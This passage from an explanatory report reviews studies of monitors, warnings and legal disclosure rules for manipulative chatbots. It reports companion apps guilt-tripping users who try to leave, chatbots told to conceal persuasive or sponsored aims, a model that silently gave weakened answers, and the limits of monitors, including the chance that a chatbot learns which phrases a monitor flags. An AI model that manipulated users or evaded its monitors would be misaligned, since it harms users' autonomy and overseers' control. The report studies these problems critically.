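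Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI after their notice, and they take this as a sign that the protection was specific to political persuasion. The chatbots in their experiments always argued against the participant's existing position, or for a random side if the participant was undecided. This design tests resistance to persuasion in general, and they leave open whether the notice would also make people resist accurate information.

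### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Participants in AI Watchdog could click a small flag beside any message that looked manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten scripted tricks. People who had read a briefing flagged about 10% of the tricks on average, compared with 4% for people who had no help, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The dismissable warning changed what people chose but did not increase the number of tricks they flagged.

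Flagging is a poor measure in the groups with warnings, because people have little reason to report a message that the cartoon dog has just warned them about. But participants also rated the presence of dark patterns in the conversations on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with dismissable warnings gave the lowest average rating, 3.1, after seeing about 13 alerts each. They may have thought the dog was usually wrong, or the alerts may have helped just by making them pause before they chose.

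People also notice manipulation without resisting it. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories or feelings more often than any other trick, at 14%, yet they followed 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants often mistook flattery and politeness for normal helpfulness. Some recognised a tactic and still accepted it, or even preferred it, because they found the reply comforting, convenient or entertaining.

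Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the participants who used DISARM for signs of resistance, and 40.5% showed none. This is not the share of warnings that people ignored. Participants sent about eight messages each, and the first warning came after the chatbot's third reply, so roughly a third of the messages came before any warning. The no-resistance category also includes curt refusals such as "just declining".

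The rest of the messages show how people resist without instruction. In 28.4% of messages, they argued with the advice itself, for instance by explaining why it did not suit their situation. In 24.0%, they redirected the chatbot by refusing a suggestion or asking for specifics or other options. Only 4.6% challenged its motives. The less often people resisted, the further they tended to move towards the chatbot's objective, though this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more. Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably linked to the direction in which beliefs moved.

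A company that judged AI Watchdog by how many messages its users reported would conclude that the most effective warning had failed. Awareness is also hard to rely on when the AI hides its intent. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, accuracy in detecting the promotion was below 10% when the chatbot was told to conceal it.

People can notice an AI's influence and still not resist it. A blocking monitor avoids this problem by stopping the message before they see it, but it still has to identify the right messages to block.

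### The difficulty of detecting manipulation from text

Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose AI Watchdog's classifier by testing nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 90 turns each. The best, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, agreed with the script on 92% of turns. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%. Such drops are common when researchers pick the best of several candidates on a small test, because the top score is usually partly luck.

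Most of the errors were false alarms. On average, the classifier caught 8.7 of the ten scripted tricks but raised an alert on 4.4 of the 18 turns that were supposed to be harmless, or about one in four. Unplanned manipulation by the chatbot explains few of these alerts, because two human coders each found a dark pattern in only 2% of a sample of such turns.

In the experiment, more than a third of the chatbot's messages contained a trick. If only one message in 100 did, the same classifier would produce about 28 false alarms for every correct alert. Users of an advisory monitor would probably soon ignore its alerts. A blocking monitor would withhold a quarter of the chatbot's harmless messages, making the chatbot nearly useless.

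The classifier also had an easier task than it would have outside the experiment. The researchers told the chatbot to describe one hotel at length and the other in one sentence, and told the classifier to look for this kind of imbalance. A company trying to steer its customers would not share its instructions with the monitor.

Smith and colleagues tried to detect subtler manipulation from the text alone and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies, and a language model labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

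kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce. In AI Watchdog, for instance, each of the two human coders found a dark pattern in 47 of 150 messages. Two people who picked 47 messages at random would agree on about 57% of the 150. The coders agreed on 90.7%, so

kappa = (0.907 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.78.

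In DISARM, agreement (kappa) between the two researchers ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. Agreement between the researchers and the language model ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, hardly better than chance.

A more capable model might do better than this one. The limited agreement between the researchers is harder to fix, because a classifier can only be as reliable as the judgements used to test it. *CogManip (2026)* compared manipulation scores from an AI judge and from human annotators for 1,680 dialogues and found a correlation of 0.459. That correlation means one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, and the human annotators differed a great deal among themselves, though the paper treats the result as strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable. If a monitor blocks a message on grounds that careful readers would dispute, the user and the chatbot's provider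 can both reasonably complain.

The warden also had only the text, yet it prevented about half of the adversary's successes in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues. The classifier in DISARM had to judge every reply separately, whereas a warden only needs to notice at some point that the chatbot is pushing the user in a bad direction. One good note can then change the final decision. An advisory monitor can therefore be useful even if it is often wrong about individual messages, unlike a monitor that blocks them.

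Access to the chatbot's plan would help both designs. Smith and colleagues suggest that future systems could use such a plan to stop a manipulative reply before the user sees it, which would turn DISARM into a blocking monitor. But their chatbot produced a plan in a convenient form because they had instructed it to. They point out that real manipulation often emerges from training, without explicit instruction. A chatbot that learned to manipulate this way may have no plan that mentions manipulation. Usually, only the provider could read the plan, and the provider may profit from the manipulation.

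### Whether a warned user should stay

Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot". The interface alerts people to manipulation, but its presence may also make them think it is safe to continue. A user who would otherwise have left might then keep talking to a chatbot that is working against them.

Their experiment could not test this, because participants had to send at least seven messages and could not leave early. The results do show that staying carried some risk. People with DISARM still moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's objective on average, a small change but probably not due to chance. They also became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, almost exactly as much as people who had no warnings.

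The researchers propose responses that depend on how severe the manipulation is. If it is mild, the interface would help people question the chatbot, for example by suggesting they ask for evidence or the other side of the argument. If it is severe or persistent, the interface would offer a clear way out: a new conversation, a different AI, a non-AI source, or simply stopping. The researchers also want the chatbot to change when a user objects, for instance by dropping its hidden objective or passing the conversation to a system that does not share it. This is a reasonable demand of a company whose chatbot manipulates people by accident, but a company that does it on purpose will not cooperate.

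A warning could easily advise users to ask for a neutral comparison table first, which can greatly reduce sponsored recommendations. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots whose instructions implied that they should favour a sponsored flight at about twice the price. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user's message asked for the table first. This advice might not work against a chatbot firmly instructed to deceive, which could fill the table with false figures.

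Counting alerts is the obvious way to decide when to take the stronger steps, but false alarms make the count unreliable. At AI Watchdog's false-alarm rate, an entirely honest chatbot would trigger about seven alerts in a 28-turn conversation. Telling people to leave after five alerts would regularly drive them away from good advice, and closing the chat at that point would also take away their choice to stay.

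## Labels required by law: saying "this is an AI" and saying what it wants

Any monitor that judges individual messages can raise false alarms. A fixed label avoids them because it shows the same words beside every chatbot, honest or manipulative. This makes it the simplest advisory design but also the weakest, since it cannot show which messages are suspicious. The European Union has required AI labels since August 2026, under a law that also bans the most harmful kinds of AI manipulation.

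### The duty to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets transparency rules. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, a company that provides a chatbot must design it so that people learn, at their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video. Organisations that publish deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places or events, must disclose that the content is artificial. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this too, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

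These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Article 50 does not require companies to disclose a chatbot's goals. The broker from the earlier example could comply with a tag reading "AI assistant" without mentioning the managed fund. Even an organisation that uses AI to read people's emotions only has to tell them that the system is operating. The Commission notes that the organisation need not explain the purpose.

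### The ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Among the AI practices it bans, harmful manipulation is the most relevant here. A practice falls under that ban only if it meets four conditions. The table applies them to the broker's chatbot, using the interpretation in the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025).

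| Condition | How the Commission interprets it | The broker's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The ban covers both the provider and the organisation that uses the system | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Nobody has to intend the manipulation, and techniques that a system picks up in training can count | Probably met, if the deadline is false |
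| The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect | People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and take one they would not otherwise have taken | Met if the deadline leads customers to buy the managed fund |
| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The answer depends on severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected | Doubtful |

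The condition on harm is the hardest to satisfy. A regulator might not consider an extra £320 in the first year a significant loss for someone with £20,000 to invest. But the fee recurs every year, and the guidelines take into account cumulative effects and the number of people affected. They also advise reading the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. A false deadline that Article 5 does not ban could still break consumer law.

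A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It does not require proof that the victim was less able to make an informed decision, because the law already assumes that these groups are less able to protect themselves. Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, but the general ban on manipulation may cover a chatbot that exploits it.

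A company cannot escape the ban just by adding a label. The Commission accepts that a deceptive technique may distort behaviour despite a notice, and the ban also protects people who know about the influence but cannot resist it. The experiments with AI Watchdog support this approach, since people often followed suggestions that came with tricks they had noticed.

A ban also differs from a blocking monitor because it doesn't require anyone to read the conversation as it happens. Regulators investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, and people who haven't noticed manipulation are unlikely to complain. The EU came closer to requiring blocking in July 2026, when it added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If a general-purpose system could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must have adequate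 safeguards, and the EU lists output filters among the options. For manipulation, the Commission's guidelines encourage clear disclosure, user controls and good industry practice, and leave the design to the company.

### A test of two disclosures

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the reasoning behind Article 50 in the week before it took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot, in two to six rounds of messages. They instructed the chatbot to win support for a policy with facts, studies and expert opinion, and not to disclose this aim. They presented the conversation to all participants as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Participants rated the policy before and after on a scale from 0 to 100.

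| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, on screen for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a permanent banner around the messages | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent | The same card with the chatbot's target position, its method, part of its instructions word for word and the fact that it would hide its aim; the banner also mentioned its instruction to change the reader's opinion | 6.3 points |

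Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to compare the AI label with no disclosure, because an ordinary significance test that finds no difference does not show that two groups are the same. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter. The two groups count as equivalent only if the data rule out both a reduction in persuasion of 3.7 points or more and an increase of that size.

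The estimated effect of the label was an increase of 0.06 points. The published confidence interval implies a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 1.23 points, so even the nearer limit was about three standard errors away:

(3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 3.0

If the label's true effect had been as large as 3.7 points, an estimate this close to zero would have occurred only about twice in 1,000 experiments. The 3.7-point limits were fairly generous, because a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence would still have fallen within them. The confidence interval gives a tighter limit. It ran from a reduction of 2.0 points to an increase of 2.1, so the label probably removed at most about a sixth of the influence.

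Disclosing the chatbot's intent halved the shift. People who saw the disclosure were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and reported arguing more against the chatbot in their heads. They also rated it about five points colder, but were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they did not simply leave early. The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 issues, although the method pulls each issue's estimate towards the average.

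As with DISARM, participants gave their final ratings right after repeated reminders of the chatbot's aim, which may have exaggerated the effect. There was no later follow-up, so it is unclear how long the protection lasted.

### Why the AI label failed

Participants noticed the label (97.8% of those who saw it recalled it afterwards), but it gave them almost no new information. In every group, 98–99% knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. A chatbot like this might qualify for Article 50's exception for obvious cases, though the Commission wants companies to interpret it narrowly. A label should matter more when people could mistake the AI for a person, for example when it imitates a relative's voice on the phone.

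However, prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of a policy such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the AI label would have been new information for most readers. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

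The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, it increased the effect by an estimated 0.11 points (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). The wording may have helped the AI, since the label called it an expert and the messages relied on evidence rather than personal stories. However, older participants seemed to respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

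Earlier studies sometimes found that people dislike AI authorship. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages do not necessarily match how much the messages change their minds, so a reader can think less of a source and still be persuaded by it.

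This makes sense if the argument itself persuades readers. A case for importing cheaper drugs is no weaker because a machine wrote it, but a reader who learns that the writer had instructions to persuade has reason to wonder what the writer left out.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that AI labels could also do harm by deepening trust in a chatbot, and that they do little for someone whose therapy chatbot reinforces a low mood over weeks or months. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign of deeper trust, because people felt about equally warm towards the chatbot with and without the label. However, the conversations in their study lasted a few minutes, and Krook is mainly concerned with long relationships.

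### Influence after a believed warning

A deepfake warning should be more likely to work than an AI label, because a video being fake is a direct reason not to believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested such warnings in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone who appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression, and some of them first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

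Many people still relied on the confession when they answered questions about the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. The task's framing may explain part of this, because people may assume a video is relevant if a researcher shows it to them and then asks about it. The finding is still a problem for advisory monitors. The heed rate usually falls because people miss a warning, doubt it or decide to ignore it, but here the video affected people's judgment even though they had accepted the warning.

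*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also reports only a modest effect from warnings. Participants saw the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video, while warnings on real websites are often easier to miss. In one experiment, a warning worked better when the person in the video had a reputation for being credible, which is encouraging for trusted public figures. The paper suggests testing warnings that also explain why someone might have made the deepfake, which would make them more like the intent disclosure that worked for chatbots.

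### How disclosure can make advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a human adviser's conflict of interest can backfire. People estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When the estimators were told about this conflict, those advisers suggested even higher values. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they ended up worse off than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

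The researchers offered two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice and want to make up for it. They may also feel morally free to give biased advice once the other person knows about the bias.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice. Refusing it would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private.

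A chatbot is unlikely to feel morally free to exaggerate, and users may not mind offending it. But a company could easily compensate for a disclosure by instructing its chatbot to push users harder. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not detect this because their chatbot was not told which disclosure each participant had seen. This sensibly isolated the effect on readers, but outside the experiment, the same company may well write both the disclosure and the chatbot's instructions.

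These findings are a reason to prefer private notes from an independent monitor such as the warden. The chatbot cannot easily adjust to private notes, and the user can reject the chatbot's advice without confronting it.

### When disclosure of intent can work

Whoever writes the disclosure must know the AI's aim and be willing to report it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had supplied them, but an AI that learned to manipulate people during training may have no such instructions to quote. A company that steers customers on purpose also has a reason to write something bland, such as "This assistant helps you find suitable investments."

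The researchers recommend making intent disclosures binding and open to audit. They suggest following the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain the main criteria. An auditor could compare the published aim with the chatbot's instructions. To find an aim missing from the instructions, the auditor would have to test the chatbot's behaviour, which again raises the problem of detecting manipulation.

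Disclosing the aim may also work less well for purchases. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, disclosure did not significantly reduce sponsored choices. That disclosure was less explicit than a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, and people may care less about being steered when choosing a book than when forming a political opinion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all the parts of their disclosure together, so it is unclear which part protected people.

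The researchers showed each participant the intent disclosure in only one conversation, and they expect that its effect may weaken as people get used to it. A law that put similar text on every sales chatbot would probably speed this up. Rules that require companion chatbots to repeat reminders during long conversations face the same risk.

Disclosing a chatbot's aim can also hurt honest persuaders. The chatbot in the experiment had instructions to argue from facts and evidence, yet people who learned its aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might meet the same reaction, and some people might reject good advice as a result.

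The remaining 6.3 points of influence may not be manipulation, since the chatbot's aim was no longer hidden and some people may have changed their minds because they found its arguments convincing. The experiment measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether their new opinions were better founded. The remaining influence is easier to judge in the broker's case, because a customer who reads the disclosure and still buys the managed fund pays the higher fee.

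## Replacing, rerouting and closing chatbot conversations

A disclosure leaves the chatbot's messages as they are and relies on the reader to judge them with the disclosure in mind. In other designs, a monitor can replace a reply or have a different model write it, or the company can close the chat. Many real examples involve companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where people talk to an AI character for company, or general chatbots that people use the same way.

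### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular, publicly available apps respond when a user tries to leave. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges of casual conversation, it said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's next reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

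In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion chatbot can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

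| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent (average) | Further seconds spent (average) | Intention to stop using the app (0–100, separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
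| Begs the user not to abandon it | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. The ratio is so high because almost everyone in the comparison group left immediately. The most effective reply kept people for only about 80 seconds longer, but a regular user says goodbye many times, so the delays could add up. Enjoyment did not seem to explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

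People rated the most effective reply, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it did not make them any more inclined to abandon the app. A company that uses it therefore runs little risk of losing customers.

These replies are a good target for a blocking monitor because goodbyes are easy to detect. The researchers found them in real conversations using a list of 60 common expressions. Two researchers then judged the apps' replies and almost always agreed, with reliability scores between 0.91 and 1 (perfect agreement), whereas the researchers in the DISARM experiment often disagreed about subtler tactics. A plain goodbye is also an obvious replacement for a manipulative reply.

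The group that received an ordinary farewell gives a rough idea of what such a replacement could achieve. If a monitor caught every hint at something left to say, the average number of further messages would fall from 3.60 to 0.23. If it caught 59% of them, the average would fall to about 1.6:

0.41 × 3.60 + 0.59 × 0.23 ≈ 1.6

This assumes that the chatbot does not try again in its next message, which an app designed to keep people talking might well do.

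### SHIELD and the difference between flagging and fixing

The 59% in that calculation is the detection rate of SHIELD, a monitor for companion chatbots that Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, built from an ordinary language model and a page of instructions. It works as follows:

1. The user sends a message and the chatbot writes a reply.
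2. SHIELD reads both and looks for five problems: encouraging over-attachment, crossing personal boundaries, acting out abuse or crime, manipulating the user into staying, and discouraging human relationships.
3. If it finds none, the conversation continues normally. Otherwise, SHIELD writes a warning message.

The researchers tested SHIELD on 100 prompts that language models had written, many of them meant to provoke a bad reply. Five general-purpose models answered the prompts, which gave 498 usable exchanges of one message and one reply. A researcher with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those (59.4%) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 434 acceptable replies (5.1%).

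Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced the share of inappropriate replies from 12.9% to 5.2%. But no users took part, and the researchers calculated the lower figure by removing every flagged reply from the count:

(64 − 38) / 498 = 5.2%

The reported reduction is therefore just the detection rate in another form. It would be accurate for a blocking monitor that withheld each flagged reply or replaced it with a harmless one. However, the sample interface shows a warning message after a bad reply. If users heeded 60% of the warnings, the reduction would be about 36%, since 0.594 × 0.60 ≈ 0.36.

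More than half of the false alarms were for replies from Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, and none were for replies from Claude Sonnet 4. A company therefore cannot assume that SHIELD would let through 95% of its own chatbot's acceptable replies. If only one reply in 100 were inappropriate, SHIELD would raise more than eight false alarms for each correct one.

When the researchers replaced the model inside SHIELD with Llama Guard 4, which Meta built for safety filtering, it flagged none of the 64 inappropriate replies. Existing filters mostly screen for overt harms such as encouragement of self-harm, so a company that has one may still have no protection against a clingy chatbot. Shorter instructions made SHIELD intervene less often. When given only the names of the five problems, it left 97.2% of acceptable replies alone but caught only 29.7% of the inappropriate ones.

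The single-exchange test also doesn't cover the researchers' main worry, dependence that develops over weeks or months. An affectionate reply may be harmless on its own but part of an unhealthy pattern when repeated over many evenings. SHIELD may do better or worse on such histories, which would also be harder for the single annotator to judge.

### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

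A provider can also judge the user's message, rather than the chatbot's reply, and choose which model answers it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon do this when its system detected signs of acute distress. A "reasoning model", which spends longer working through the context before it answers, would reply "regardless of which model a person first selected". This is blocking by the test used for the other designs, because the user cannot see what the model they selected would have written.

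Later that month, OpenAI began testing the system, and paying subscribers complained. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who objected to "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and argued that adults should be able to choose the model that suits their tolerance for risk. Nield reported that users could not turn the routing off and often could not tell when it happened.

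Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switches models only temporarily, for individual messages, and that ChatGPT will say which model is active if the user asks (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. Turley also described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which, as The Decoder pointed out, is much broader than the acute distress in the original announcement. A broader trigger catches more people in trouble, but also people writing a sad story or talking about an old loss.

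The only evidence that this routing helps is OpenAI's own statements. The company said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently, but neither the announcement nor Turley's reply gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the router. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in replies that fall short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations, but that figure is for an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, not for the router. If anything, a better default model reduces the benefit of switching away from it.

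Anthropic faced a similar dispute in June 2026 over a safeguard meant to prevent misuse rather than protect the user. When someone asked its model Claude Fable 5 for help with certain kinds of advanced AI development, the model could give a deliberately weakened answer without saying so. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and that its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology already came with a visible notice. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, within days of the release, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, though the restriction itself remained.

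Once users know that hidden switches can happen, they have a reason to doubt any disappointing answer, including the great majority that no safeguard has affected.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a more open version for later models. A notice explains each switch, and a label names the model that answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, but they still don't get the original model's answer. The conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. This system shows that a provider can reroute messages openly, but it covers requests about cybersecurity, biology and AI development, so it is not evidence of how someone in distress would react to a notice.

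Rerouting is useful when a model handles a situation badly by accident. Like any monitor that the provider runs, it offers little protection from a company that manipulates customers on purpose.

### A guardian that advises the model

Most safety filters classify a request and, if it looks harmful, return a fixed refusal. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, try to avoid unnecessary refusals by sending advice to the chatbot instead:

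1. A small "guardian" model reads the user's request and writes a label and a short explanation of any concern.
2. If it has no concern, the chatbot receives the request unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the software puts the explanation in front of the request, and the chatbot answers the two together.

If *x* is the request, *c* the label, *e* the explanation and *f* the chatbot, the two designs produce these answers to a flagged request:

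- Filter: answer = fixed refusal for *c*
- Guardian as advisor: answer = *f*(*c*, *e*, *x*)

In one example, a user asks for romantic writing. The guardian's explanation steers the chatbot towards a version that is not explicit, whereas a filter would have refused the request. The guardian advises the model rather than the user, so it is not an advisory monitor despite its name. The user sees only the finished answer and may not know that a guardian influenced it.

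The guardian, called GuardAdvisor, correctly handled 95.1% of harmless requests and 86.0% of harmful ones. Its advice also improved answers from GPT-4o-mini. On requests with typos and other noise, answers with advice won 63.1% of comparisons against answers without it and lost 34.3%. On requests that tested whether the model was honest about its limits, answers with advice won 68.8%. But poor advice made answers worse. When GPT-4o acted as the guardian for the noisy requests, answers with advice won 39.5% of comparisons and lost 59.1%.

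Huang and colleagues state that the design substantially reduces unnecessary refusals, but their main text supports this with two worked examples rather than a count of refusals. They measured the delay more carefully and found that the design added 2% to 10% to the total response time, depending on how many requests were harmful, since each flagged request needs a second answer.

None of these tests involved manipulation by the chatbot. The guardian reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a companion chatbot's attempt to guilt-trip the user. A developer could adapt it to read the chatbot's draft and request another version. This might work well for a chatbot that learned manipulative habits in training but generally follows instructions. A chatbot with a hidden objective could ignore the advice or use it to learn which phrases the monitor flags, so the monitor would need to be able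 to withhold the second draft too.

### Rewriting can change the meaning

A monitor could also edit the message and keep the useful parts. In the broker's chat, it might remove the false deadline and leave the description of the two funds. This sounds less drastic than deleting the whole reply, but it is hard to get a language model to make only the requested change.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students'. They measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts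 with similar meanings are close together.

The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

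A monitor that made this kind of mistake could tell the broker's customer that the managed fund is cheaper, or soften a justified warning about risk. The experiment used student essays and instructions to improve them, so it does not show how often a monitor would distort a chatbot's message. It is still a good reason to prefer simple interventions, such as deleting a sentence or inserting text that someone has checked in advance. Marking the edit and offering the original on request would let the user catch errors and turn the block into a soft stop.

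### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI eventually chose a measure that, unlike these monitors, does not depend on judging messages. On 29 October 2025, facing lawsuits from families of teenagers who had died, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its AI characters. About 10% of the app's 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually until the cut-off on 25 November. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the restriction took effect on that date. The company also introduced a new age-checking system and promised teenagers other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

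The company explained that it had received questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If that concern is right, a better filter would not have solved the problem, because the relationship as a whole could cause harm even if every message passed the filter. SHIELD's single-exchange test would also miss such harm.

Closing the chat to children avoids false alarms about messages but introduces errors in judging users' ages. An adult mistaken for a child loses the service, and a child who passes for an adult keeps it with no added protection. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks the day after the announcement, even as child safety advocates praised the decision. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's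 use of Character.AI, describes the app's age enforcement as weak and notes that it was easy to sign up with a false age. The study has only anecdotal evidence that young people still get in, so the share who do is unknown.

Stricter checks also have drawbacks. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) collected accounts from users of companion chatbots. One user left a platform after it demanded a face scan, fearing they would be hacked or identified. Others wrote that many teenagers used these apps for comfort, for creativity and to get through hard times. Some of these users supported limits on sexual content but thought a sudden, complete ban would also remove the helpful uses. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reported similar distress among some heavy users as the cut-off began.

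Such accounts cannot show whether teenagers were better or worse off on average. People who miss a service are more likely to write about it than people who are glad to be rid of it, and people would also be distressed at losing a companion if the app had made them dependent on it. The company based its decision on news reports and on feedback from regulators, experts and parents, and did not present a measured benefit. Character.AI had a month in which it could have removed access for some users later than others and compared the groups. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company has since gone bankrupt.

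### Reminders, crisis links and alerts to parents

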